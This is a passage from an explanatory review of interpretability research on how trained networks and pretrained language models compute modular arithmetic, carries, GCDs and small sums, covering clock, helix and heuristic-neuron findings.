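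Zhong and colleagues could change which method networks learned by changing the strength of attention. Weak attention led to the pizza and strong attention to the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Many networks used neither method in a pure form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy arranged their numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6–12% among those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those methods for future work to analyze.

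### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025 argue that these differences are smaller than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the clock, the pizza and the solutions of simpler networks as versions of one procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

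In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. The match is approximate, since a prime such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors, and the groups have no sharp boundaries. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only as the logarithm of *p*. Their trained networks followed the same pattern, except those with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which used about *p*/2 frequencies.

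Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published. Just after the attention step, where the two methods should differ, the supposed clock network contained the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network. The researchers conclude that the clock representation "does not occur naturally in practice".

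That conclusion is about one stage of the calculation. In deeper transformers, McCracken and colleagues also found later layers that contain the clock-style term for the sum of the angles. The disagreement is also partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. Two people who add from the rightmost digit, one on paper and one on an abacus, use the same algorithm in a general description but different ones in a more detailed description. On either view, networks find exact methods for this task that are very different from a lookup table, and small changes in network design affect the details of those methods.

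The approach also appears in a network that generates images rather than predicting tokens. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, used the letters A to W for the numbers 0 to 22 and trained an image generator to draw the letter for the sum of two others, modulo 23. They put each pair and its reverse in the same set, either training or test, so the network could not succeed on the test just by ignoring the order. The network grokked, and its internal signals matched the same trigonometric identities.

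### Multiplication by discrete logarithms

Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to addition, as Power and colleagues pointed out. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6 before they repeat. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers adds their discrete logarithms modulo 6.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
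|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm (base 3) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

We can multiply 6 by 4 modulo 7 by adding their base-3 logarithms, 3 and 4, to get 7. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so a logarithm of 7 is equivalent to 1, and the number with logarithm 1 is 3. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

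Earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a more complicated method than for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and found the same dense pattern when the numbers were in their usual order. When Nguyen sorted them by discrete logarithm, only four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 hidden units responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network seems to multiply by converting the numbers to discrete logarithms and adding those as angles.

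Follow-up experiments found similar patterns for ten primes and, modulo 113, in about 80% of training runs. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because it rests on patterns in the weights and activity, not ablation. Still, it shows that the apparent mess came from the order researchers had listed the numbers in.

### A closed table

These networks were trained only on pairs of numbers and their answers, with no trigonometry or logarithms supplied. They learned a compact method that also works on pairs they had not seen. This disproves the claim that neural networks can only memorise or learn shortcuts, because every possible sum was tested and a faulty rule would have produced some wrong answers.

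But the finite table also makes the task unlike ordinary addition. A network trained modulo 113 has no token for 113, so it can't attempt 113 + 1. Its training examples are spread over the whole table, and both numbers in every unseen pair appear in other pairs it was trained on. The inputs never get longer, and the network never has to carry from one digit to the next. Extending the same design to ordinary sums of numbers with up to twenty digits would require a separate token for each of 10²⁰ numbers.

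Modular addition overlaps somewhat with ordinary addition. The last digit of an ordinary sum is the sum of the last digits modulo 10, and large language models use similar waves when they add small numbers. But every other digit also depends on a carry. Longer training on harder arithmetic does not reliably lead to grokking, and an attempt to produce it on multi-digit multiplication failed.

### The delay when numbers have digits

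*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) studied grokking on a task that does involve digits and carries. A transformer reads a whole number up to 200,000 and writes the next number in its Collatz sequence, which is half the number if it is even, or three times the number plus one if it is odd. All the networks fitted their training examples within 1,500 updates. Networks trained on enough different numbers generalised at about the same time as they fitted the examples, and the long delay appeared only in those trained on fewer.

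The number of training examples needed depended on the base in which the numbers were written. In base 6, about 400 were enough for 90% accuracy on unseen numbers, compared with about 6,000 in base 8. Carries seem to be the reason. When a number in base 6 is tripled, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit. A 2, for example, always produces a carry of 1, whatever carry arrives from the right. In base 8, the incoming carry can matter too. Tripling a 5 gives 15, which produces a carry of 1, but an incoming carry of 1 makes it 16, which produces a carry of 2. A carry in base 8 can therefore affect digits far to its left, as in long addition.

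Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need fewer examples. They needed roughly 400 to 2,050, compared with 5,100 to 7,450 for the other bases. Shorter inputs don't explain the difference, since base 6 needed fewer examples than base 8 even though numbers are longer in base 6. When the rule multiplied by 5 instead of 3, bases divisible by 5 were the ones that needed fewer examples.

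With enough examples, the networks reached full accuracy in all six bases, though only on numbers from the same range as the training set. With slightly too few examples, the networks in bases 8 and 16 learned something close to the rule, but they were less accurate on sums with longer chains of digits that could pass a carry along.

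## Exact and partial rules that skip the written steps

The school method of addition works out one carry at a time, so a 100-digit sum takes 100 successive steps, more steps than many transformers have layers. A network that answers long sums without written steps could still be using an exact rule, because some exact methods do many of the steps at the same time.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) also calls these methods shortcuts, but in a different sense. Its shortcuts give the same answers as a step-by-step procedure in far fewer successive steps, and they can be correct on every input. "Parallel shortcut" is a clearer name for them.

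### Carrying as an automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. It reads symbols one at a time, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and the symbol. A light switch, for example, has two states, on and off. If the light is off at first, it is on after any odd number of presses.

Carrying also has two states, a carry of 0 or 1. The automaton reads the columns of a sum from right to left, and each column affects the carry in one of three ways.

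| Action | Digits add up to | Carry out if 0 comes in | Carry out if 1 comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 10 or more | 1 | 1 |
| Pass on | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorb | 8 or less | 0 | 0 |

In 347 + 256, the units column creates a carry, the tens column passes it on and the hundreds column absorbs it.

Two neighbouring columns taken together also create, pass on or absorb a carry. The pair does whatever the left column does, unless the left column passes on, in which case the pair does whatever the right column does. In 347 + 256, the tens and units together create a carry, and the group absorbs once the hundreds are included. Combining the hundreds and tens first gives a pair that absorbs, and the group still absorbs once the units are included. The grouping doesn't change the result as long as the columns stay in order.

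Different parts of a long sum can therefore be worked out at the same time. With eight columns, the first round combines each column's action with that of its right-hand neighbour, the second joins these pairs into groups of four, and the third forms groups of eight. Every column then has its incoming carry, so all the digits of the answer can be worked out at once. Each round doubles the size of the groups, so 100 columns need seven rounds and 1,000 columns need ten.

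Attention allows an even shorter method. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right that does not pass carries on. The incoming carry is 1 if that column creates a carry and 0 otherwise. For the hundreds column of 347 + 256, the nearest such column is the units, which creates a carry. Liu and colleagues call this kind of automaton a memory unit, because it keeps the last value written to it, and show that one transformer layer can simulate it. A network that adds would still need to bring the two digits of each column together and compute the answer digits.

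### How many layers are enough

Liu and colleagues proved results about how many layers a transformer needs to simulate an automaton, which means giving the right state after every symbol, for every possible sequence of a given length *T*. A parallel shortcut is a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than *T*. They also limit the network's width, roughly the number of values it handles at each position, because a wide enough network could store the answer to every sequence.

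| Automaton | Layers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any with *Q* states | At most proportional to log *T* | Width depends only on *Q* |
| Any solvable one with *Q* states | At most proportional to *Q*² log *Q*, whatever *T* is | Width can grow exponentially or faster with *Q*, and part of it in proportion to *T* |
| Position on a line of *n* squares, with moves left and right | 2, whatever *n* and *T* are | Width grows with *n* and *T*, and the network needs an extra operation called max-pooling |
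| Any that is not solvable | No fixed number is enough for all *T* | Width at most polynomial in *T*, numbers stored with at most about log *T* bits, and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

An automaton is solvable, roughly, if a chain of counters and memory units can reproduce it. The counters return to zero after a fixed number, as a light switch does after two presses. This result uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which splits automata into simple parts. Carrying is solvable because it is a single memory unit, but tracking the order of five objects while someone rearranges them is not solvable.

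TC⁰ and NC¹ are the sets of problems that two kinds of shallow circuit can solve. Computer scientists generally expect the two sets to differ, but *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still describes this as a conjecture.

The theorems give a separate network for each length *T*, rather than one that works at every length, and some of these networks must get wider as *T* grows. They show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

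### What training finds

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. Even the smallest task had more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorised them. For every automaton, the best of 20 networks trained with a suitable number of layers gave the right state more than 99% of the time on new sequences of the same length.

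The 19 tasks did not include carrying, but they did include a closely related one, tracking a position on a line of four squares. One layer was enough for 99.9% accuracy on it. Carrying is like tracking a position on a line of two squares, where creating a carry moves the position to one end, absorbing a carry moves it to the other, and passing a carry on leaves it where it is. Tracking the order of five objects needed 13 layers to exceed 99% accuracy.

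Training was unreliable, however. On the light-switch task, the best two-layer network reached 99.8% accuracy, but the median over 20 runs was 83.0%. Guessing would give 50%.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on light-switch sequences of 40 symbols, with "press" and "do nothing" equally likely. Accuracy fell sharply when they made presses much rarer or more common, and when they tested longer sequences. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a stored state after each symbol, made no mistakes in either test.

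The transformers may have been counting the presses and then using what they had learned about which counts are odd. Only about one random sequence of 40 symbols in a thousand contains 30 or more presses, so such counts were rare in training. The transformers became less accurate as the count moved away from its usual value, which fits this explanation. Unfamiliar positions in the sequence also reduced accuracy. Randomly shifting the position labels during training improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not make it perfect.

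A parallel shortcut can therefore turn into a shortcut in the ordinary sense. Counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd is an exact method if the check works for every total. A network that has learned the check only for common totals will do well on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Liu and colleagues got transformers to work on longer sequences by having them write out each state and attend mainly to recent symbols, but this is slower than the parallel method.

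Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal workings of language models trained to track objects as they were rearranged. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into groups that doubled in size from layer to layer, as in the method for carries described above. The researchers found no evidence that the models followed the rearrangements one by one.

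Other models first tracked whether the rearrangement amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible final orders. They then combined groups to choose among the remaining orders, but this step seemed hard for them to learn robustly, and some did worse on long sequences as a result. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, although Li and colleagues could influence it with an intermediate training task. The odd-or-even test is exact but only narrows the options, so one network can combine a reliable partial rule with a less reliable calculation.

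Tracking objects remains difficult in more realistic settings. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the task into computer code in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* and found that transformers still failed, while some recurrent networks did well. A transformer that writes enough steps can follow any finite automaton, which removes the theoretical limit, but in practice models differ widely. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which items swapped rooms. Using only their own reasoning, three models solved all five and five models solved at most one.

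### Carries in networks trained to add

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) looked for this kind of calculation in networks that add. Quirke and Barez had earlier trained a one-layer transformer that reached about 99% accuracy but answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1,001. The faulty rule that uses only the next column to the right to work out each carry gives the same answer.

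Their new networks had more layers, usually two or three. The researchers also altered 60% of the training examples to make rare cases, such as long chains of carries, more common. These extra examples were not enough by themselves, and the smallest network that clearly improved had two layers and three attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side). Of the 46 networks in the study, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The accurate addition networks could solve sums such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, where a carry from the units passes through eight more columns.

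Inside these networks, Quirke and colleagues found signals that mark each column as definitely producing a carry, definitely not producing one, or undecided, which correspond to creating, absorbing and passing on a carry. The networks settle the undecided columns by combining them with columns further to the right. In four networks, the researchers replaced the internal signal for one carry with the signal from another sum. This changed only the answer digit that depended on that carry, and similar replacements that left the carry the same had no such effect.

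The researchers also switched off everything outside the circuit they had identified. In one network for five-digit sums, the remaining 48 of 152 components preserved 94% of the original accuracy, or 62% under a harsher version of the test. A random set of 48 components preserved none. This is good evidence that a small transformer can learn to handle long carry chains in a single pass. But each network handled numbers of only one length, so the result does not show that the method extends to longer ones.

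### A list of divisors

Some networks learn rules that are harder to classify. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division. For 160 and 120, it divides 160 by 120, leaving a remainder of 40, and then divides 120 by 40, leaving no remainder, so the GCD is 40.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to write the GCD of two numbers up to a million without intermediate steps. When the numbers were in base ten, the network was right for 84.7% of random pairs, but about 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1. On a test in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common, the network got only 13 of the 100 values right.

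Those 13 values come from multiplying 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 by 1, 5 or 25. For any pair, the network outputs the largest number on this list that divides both. If it always did so, it would be right for about 84% of random pairs, which is close to its actual score. A network given numbers in base two has a list that contains only powers of two.

| True GCD | 4 | 7 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
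| Answer in base ten | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Answer in base two | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 32 |

The lists depend on the base because a number's last few digits show some of its divisors. In base two, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100. Both end in at least two zeros, so both are divisible by 4, which is their GCD. In the same base, 7 is 111 and 14 is 1110. They have no final zeros in common, so the network answers 1 instead of 7. The network got 38 GCDs right in base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but only two in base 31. Making the network larger hardly helped. In base 30, a network with 714 million parameters scored 93.4%, and one with fewer than 300,000 scored 93.3%.

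The list can grow with longer training. In base 1,000, one network predicted 13 GCDs correctly after 84 epochs of 300,000 examples each, then showed no visible progress for about 100 epochs. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%, and it soon learned GCDs that are multiples of 3. This resembles grokking, except that the network never memorised a training set, because its examples were always new.

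Training on more small numbers and more large GCDs extended the list further, and the best networks got 91 of the 100 GCDs right. Charton compares the method to a sieve, because it adds prime divisors one after another, and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. Any finite list leaves out some primes, so this method cannot be exact for all numbers.

When all GCDs were equally common in training, accuracy on random pairs in base ten went from 81% to 6% and then 4% over three successive epochs. Accuracy alone hides the fact that the network was still grouping pairs by the same divisors, but its answer for each group kept changing. For pairs that were not both divisible by 2 or both by 5, it answered 1 in one epoch, either 11 or 19 in the next, and then 73.

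### The right calculation for the wrong number of steps

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a task with repeated steps. It starts from an odd number *n* in a version of the Collatz sequence. As long as the number is odd, replace it with (3*n* + 1)/2, which makes it larger. Once it is even, keep halving it until it is odd again. Starting from 13, the sequence is 13, 20, 10, 5, so there is one rise followed by two halvings. With *k* rises and *k*′ halvings, the result is

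((3/2)^*k* × (*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*k*′

The last binary digits of *n* determine both *k* and *k*′. The number of 1s at the end is *k*. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, which ends in a single 1, so it has one rise. Determining *k*′ requires more of the final digits. Each combination of *k* and *k*′ occurs in one of every 2^(*k* + *k*′) odd numbers, so combinations with many steps are rare.

Charton and Narayanan trained a separate transformer for every base from 2 to 57 to give the final result directly, each on about 300 million examples with numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. It rose in sudden jumps during training, and at each jump a network learned new combinations of rises and halvings, in nearly the same order whatever the base.

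| Combinations learned (rises, halvings) | Share of odd numbers covered so far | Bases that stopped near this level |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 3 |
| also (2, 1) | 37.5% | 11 |
| also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.25% | 5, 13, 19 and others |
| also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% | 7, 21, 27 and others |

The networks were almost always right on the combinations they had learned and almost always wrong on the others. For example, the base-11 network scored at least 96.6% on the binary endings it had learned and below 1% on the rest.

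The wrong answers followed a pattern too. In base 27, 71.4% of answers were right, and another 21.6% were the right answer multiplied by a power of two, which is what the network would produce if it halved too few times. For 13, stopping after one halving gives 10 instead of 5. Other errors matched the result of too few rises. Charton and Narayanan conclude that in more than 90% of failures the network did the right calculation for the wrong number of steps. They infer this from the answers, without examining the network's internal workings, but random errors would almost never be exact multiples of such large numbers.

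Even the best networks had limits of this kind. In the main test, the base-24 network was always wrong on numbers with 11 or more rises, such as 2,047, which is eleven 1s in binary. Only one odd number in 1,024 has that many rises, so these errors barely lowered its score, which was 99.7%. When Charton and Narayanan made long runs of rises as common as short ones in training, the base-24 network's score rose to 100% after rounding. But the same change reduced the odd-base networks' scores to almost zero, so training more on rare cases does not help every network.

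Charton and Narayanan argue that the hard part is working out how many times to repeat a step, not doing the arithmetic. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's results are consistent with this, since networks that took only one Collatz step reached full accuracy in every base given enough examples. It is unknown how the odd-base networks recognise binary endings. When Charton and Narayanan trained similar networks only to convert numbers between bases, just 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy.

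### Exact on part of the domain

By the usual definition, Charton and Narayanan's base-24 network uses a shortcut, because its rule fails on numbers with many rises. They write, however, that their networks "do not rely on shortcuts" but learn deep mathematical properties of the problem. Their results show that a shortcut need not be superficial, since this one includes most of the correct procedure.

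A network can apply an exact rule to some inputs and a predictable wrong rule to others, so "algorithm" and "shortcut" do not cover every case. Describing where such a network's rule is exact and what it does on other inputs is more informative than either label.

One could call any of these rules an algorithm by restricting its domain to the inputs it gets right. How useful that is depends on whether someone can recognise those inputs without knowing the answer. For the Collatz networks this is easy, because a number's binary ending shows which combination of steps it needs. The base-ten GCD network is exact for pairs whose GCD is on its list, but checking whether a pair qualifies means computing the GCD another way.

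## How pretrained language models add small numbers

Pretrained language models learn to predict text of every kind, and sums make up only a small part of it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) nevertheless found that Llama 3.1 8B, released by Meta in 2024, correctly added 98% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 without written steps. Much of the detailed research concerns this model and others of similar size. They are tiny by 2026 standards, but anyone can download them and alter their activations, the numbers that each component outputs. They also represent each whole number up to at least 360 as one token, so a single forward pass produces the whole answer to a small sum.

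Researchers disagree about how pretrained language models add small numbers during the forward pass. Some describe many crude rules that together determine the answer, and others describe a method similar to the one small networks use for modular addition.

### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuit behind arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main tool was activation patching, which tests one component at a time. For the problem 226 − 68 = 158, it works as follows:

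1. Run the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17 = 38, and record every component's activations.
2. Run the model on 226 − 68, but replace one component's activations with those recorded for 21 + 17.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

A large change means that the answer depends on that component. Averaging over many pairs of problems gives a ranking of all the components.

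Ablation then tests whether the highest-ranked components are enough. The researchers replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages over many problems, which removes information about the particular problem. They measured the logit of the right answer, the raw score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities, as a fraction of the highest logit. The circuit's faithfulness is

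(score with the circuit − score with everything averaged) / (score of the whole model − score with everything averaged)

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The circuit in Llama 3 8B averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The test used only problems the model had answered correctly.

In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. The feed-forward steps, which process each position separately, then compute the answer there. A simple classifier could extract the right answer from the activations only at that last position, and only from about halfway through the model's 32 layers onward.

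### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues next examined individual neurons, the units that make up the feed-forward steps. In the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern in the problem and raise the logits of answers that fit it.

| Operation | When the neuron responds | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
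| Subtraction | The result is between 150 and 180 | Numbers in that range |
| Subtraction | The result is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288 and others |
| Subtraction | The two numbers are equal | 0 |
| Addition | The result is between 240 and 270 | Mostly numbers in the 250s |

Several neurons of this kind can together subtract 68 from 226, though none can do it alone. Suppose one boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts even results, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 are boosted by all three. A fourth neuron that boosts results from 150 to 160 leaves 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because many separate rules contribute to the answer in no particular order.

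The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, but this figure depends on how they defined a match. Their list of patterns included many ranges, remainders and digit combinations, and a neuron matched a pattern if the pattern fitted at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly. The ablation results are stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. For a given problem, switching off neurons of several types whose patterns applied to it harmed performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns did not apply.

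The researchers also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. Slightly more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, on average, so the errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But those neurons together gave the right answer a little less support. The difference was small, so it explains only part of the errors.

The heuristics also develop gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of neurons built up over the course of training. The model's developers published copies saved along the way, and in the earlier copies, neurons from this final set already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, or that an exact method was replacing them, as happens in grokking.

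### Approximate size and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, on sums of numbers up to 260. It then scored 99.7% on sums kept out of training. They also read off the answer the model would have given at each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the correct sum.

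The scores for possible answers rise and fall in waves. Long waves raise the scores of numbers of roughly the right size, while short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers that leave the right remainder when divided by the period. The table shows how four waves would score some candidates for 15 + 93 = 108 if the waves counted equally. A wave with period *T* gives candidate *c* a score of cos(2π(*c* − 108)/*T*).

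| Candidate | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 103 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 106 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| **108** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4** |

The short waves easily separate 108 from its neighbours but not from 98. The long wave does separate 108 from 98, but only by a small margin.

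To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of its attention and feed-forward steps.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From feed-forward steps only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward steps therefore contribute most to estimating the size of the answer, while attention contributes more to the exact remainder. The errors also fit this account. Without long waves in the feed-forward steps, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. It missed by less than 6 when short waves were removed from attention.

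Models without this extra training showed similar waves when the prompt included four worked examples. Their wrong answers were often off by a multiple of 10, as were 93% of those from GPT-J, a model from 2021. Zhou and colleagues could not look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all the errors they found in those models were also multiples of 10. Those errors are weak evidence for waves, because someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry from the units is also off by 10.

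In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a comparable split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They traced how features, or recurring patterns of activity, influence one another as the model produces an answer. One path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 88 to 97 and a last digit of 5 leave 95 as the only possible answer. One feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5, like an entry in a lookup table. The tracing captures only part of the model's computation, so other paths may contribute.

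### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a language model represents numbers internally as a helix, which winds around as it climbs, like a spiral staircase. The height increases steadily with the number, while the winding follows four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Nine values describe each number, one for the height and two for its position on each circle.

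"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" fitted a helix to GPT-J's activations for numbers and tested the fit by patching. The researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix's approximation of those for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activations. An approximation from principal component analysis with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect.

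GPT-J then seems to add in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark say this is the clock method for modular addition, which adds angles.

The evidence is weakest for the step that combines the two helices. The clock method needs the products of cosines and sines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation in the model. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and they say the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix did less well than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't fully describe how the models represent numbers.

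The helix and the heuristics may partly be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron whose activation repeats every 10 numbers responds most to results with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a last-digit heuristic. One with a long period would look like a range heuristic. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but only as part of a more complicated mechanism. It is still disputed whether the parts form a coherent procedure.

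### From sums to months

Evidence that language models use a procedure to add comes from questions that do not look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and only then convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places round it.

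The researchers showed this by moving activations between the two kinds of question. When they inserted the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. It never answered these sums with a month, which suggests that the inserted result had not yet been converted into a month. They got similar results for weekdays and hours.

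The model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it does not need to represent the hundreds when it works with months. The periods they found were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so waves with these periods have the same values at 14 and 114.

Much of the addition happens in just 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons form groups, each working out the sum for one period. Two of them track whether the answer is odd or even, and without those two the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers.

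The experiments also show that when the model got a question about months wrong, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month. For wrong answers to questions such as "twenty months after October", where the total is 10 + 20 = 30, moving the internal result into an addition problem still produced the right total in 63% of cases. Scoring only the final answer would have counted these cases as failures to add.

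The same few neurons do the same job in four different tasks, which is better evidence of a general method than high accuracy on sums. A much smaller network can also learn to reuse an adding mechanism. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, sometimes giving it letters that stood for numbers. The network used the same feed-forward step for numbers and letters, and it got 99.4% of a test set of unseen number pairs right.

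Feucht and colleagues studied only one large model, though, and they did not work out how it converts a total into a month. To steer its answers by changing only the waves, they had to make them ten times stronger than normal, so other signals probably affect the answer too.

### The same problem in symbols, words and code

A method that does not depend on notation should also work when a problem is written in words instead of symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format had a large effect on accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9% of multiplications written as code, 75.4% of those in symbols and 65.3% of those in words.

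Despite these differences, the model relied on many of the same neurons for all three formats. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later feed-forward steps preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, and performance fell quickly when they were removed. For problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, the researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

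Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit. The transfer experiment is weaker evidence for this than its percentages make it appear. The copied activations came from neurons that produce the answer, during an attempt that had already produced the right one, so they may have carried that answer across. The experiment shows that the same neurons can deliver an answer in either format, but not why they failed to do so the first time.

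The shared neurons do not always keep the same role across formats. On average, only 30.6% of them (53.9% for addition) had exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped far more than chance would predict. A neuron that seems to detect a range when the problem is written in symbols may match an additional pattern when it is written in code, so the labels are less stable than the neurons' contribution to the answer.

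All three formats use ordinary digits, so the results do not conflict with the steep drop in accuracy that Yan and colleagues found when they replaced digits with letters. A model must learn to read those letters as numbers before it can add them.

### A carry that is almost there

When a model writes a small sum as a single token, the carry from one digit to the next isn't visible in its output. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carries between tokens by asking Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit per token, to add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must estimate each carry before it has written the columns that produce it.

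A carry is a whole number, but the model's internal signal for it seems to vary continuously. Wen and colleagues describe this with a quantity they call the carry potential:

*Φ* = *s*₁/10 + *s*₂/100 + *s*₃/1,000 + …

Here *s*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *s*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding *Φ* down to a whole number gives the correct carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so *Φ* for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

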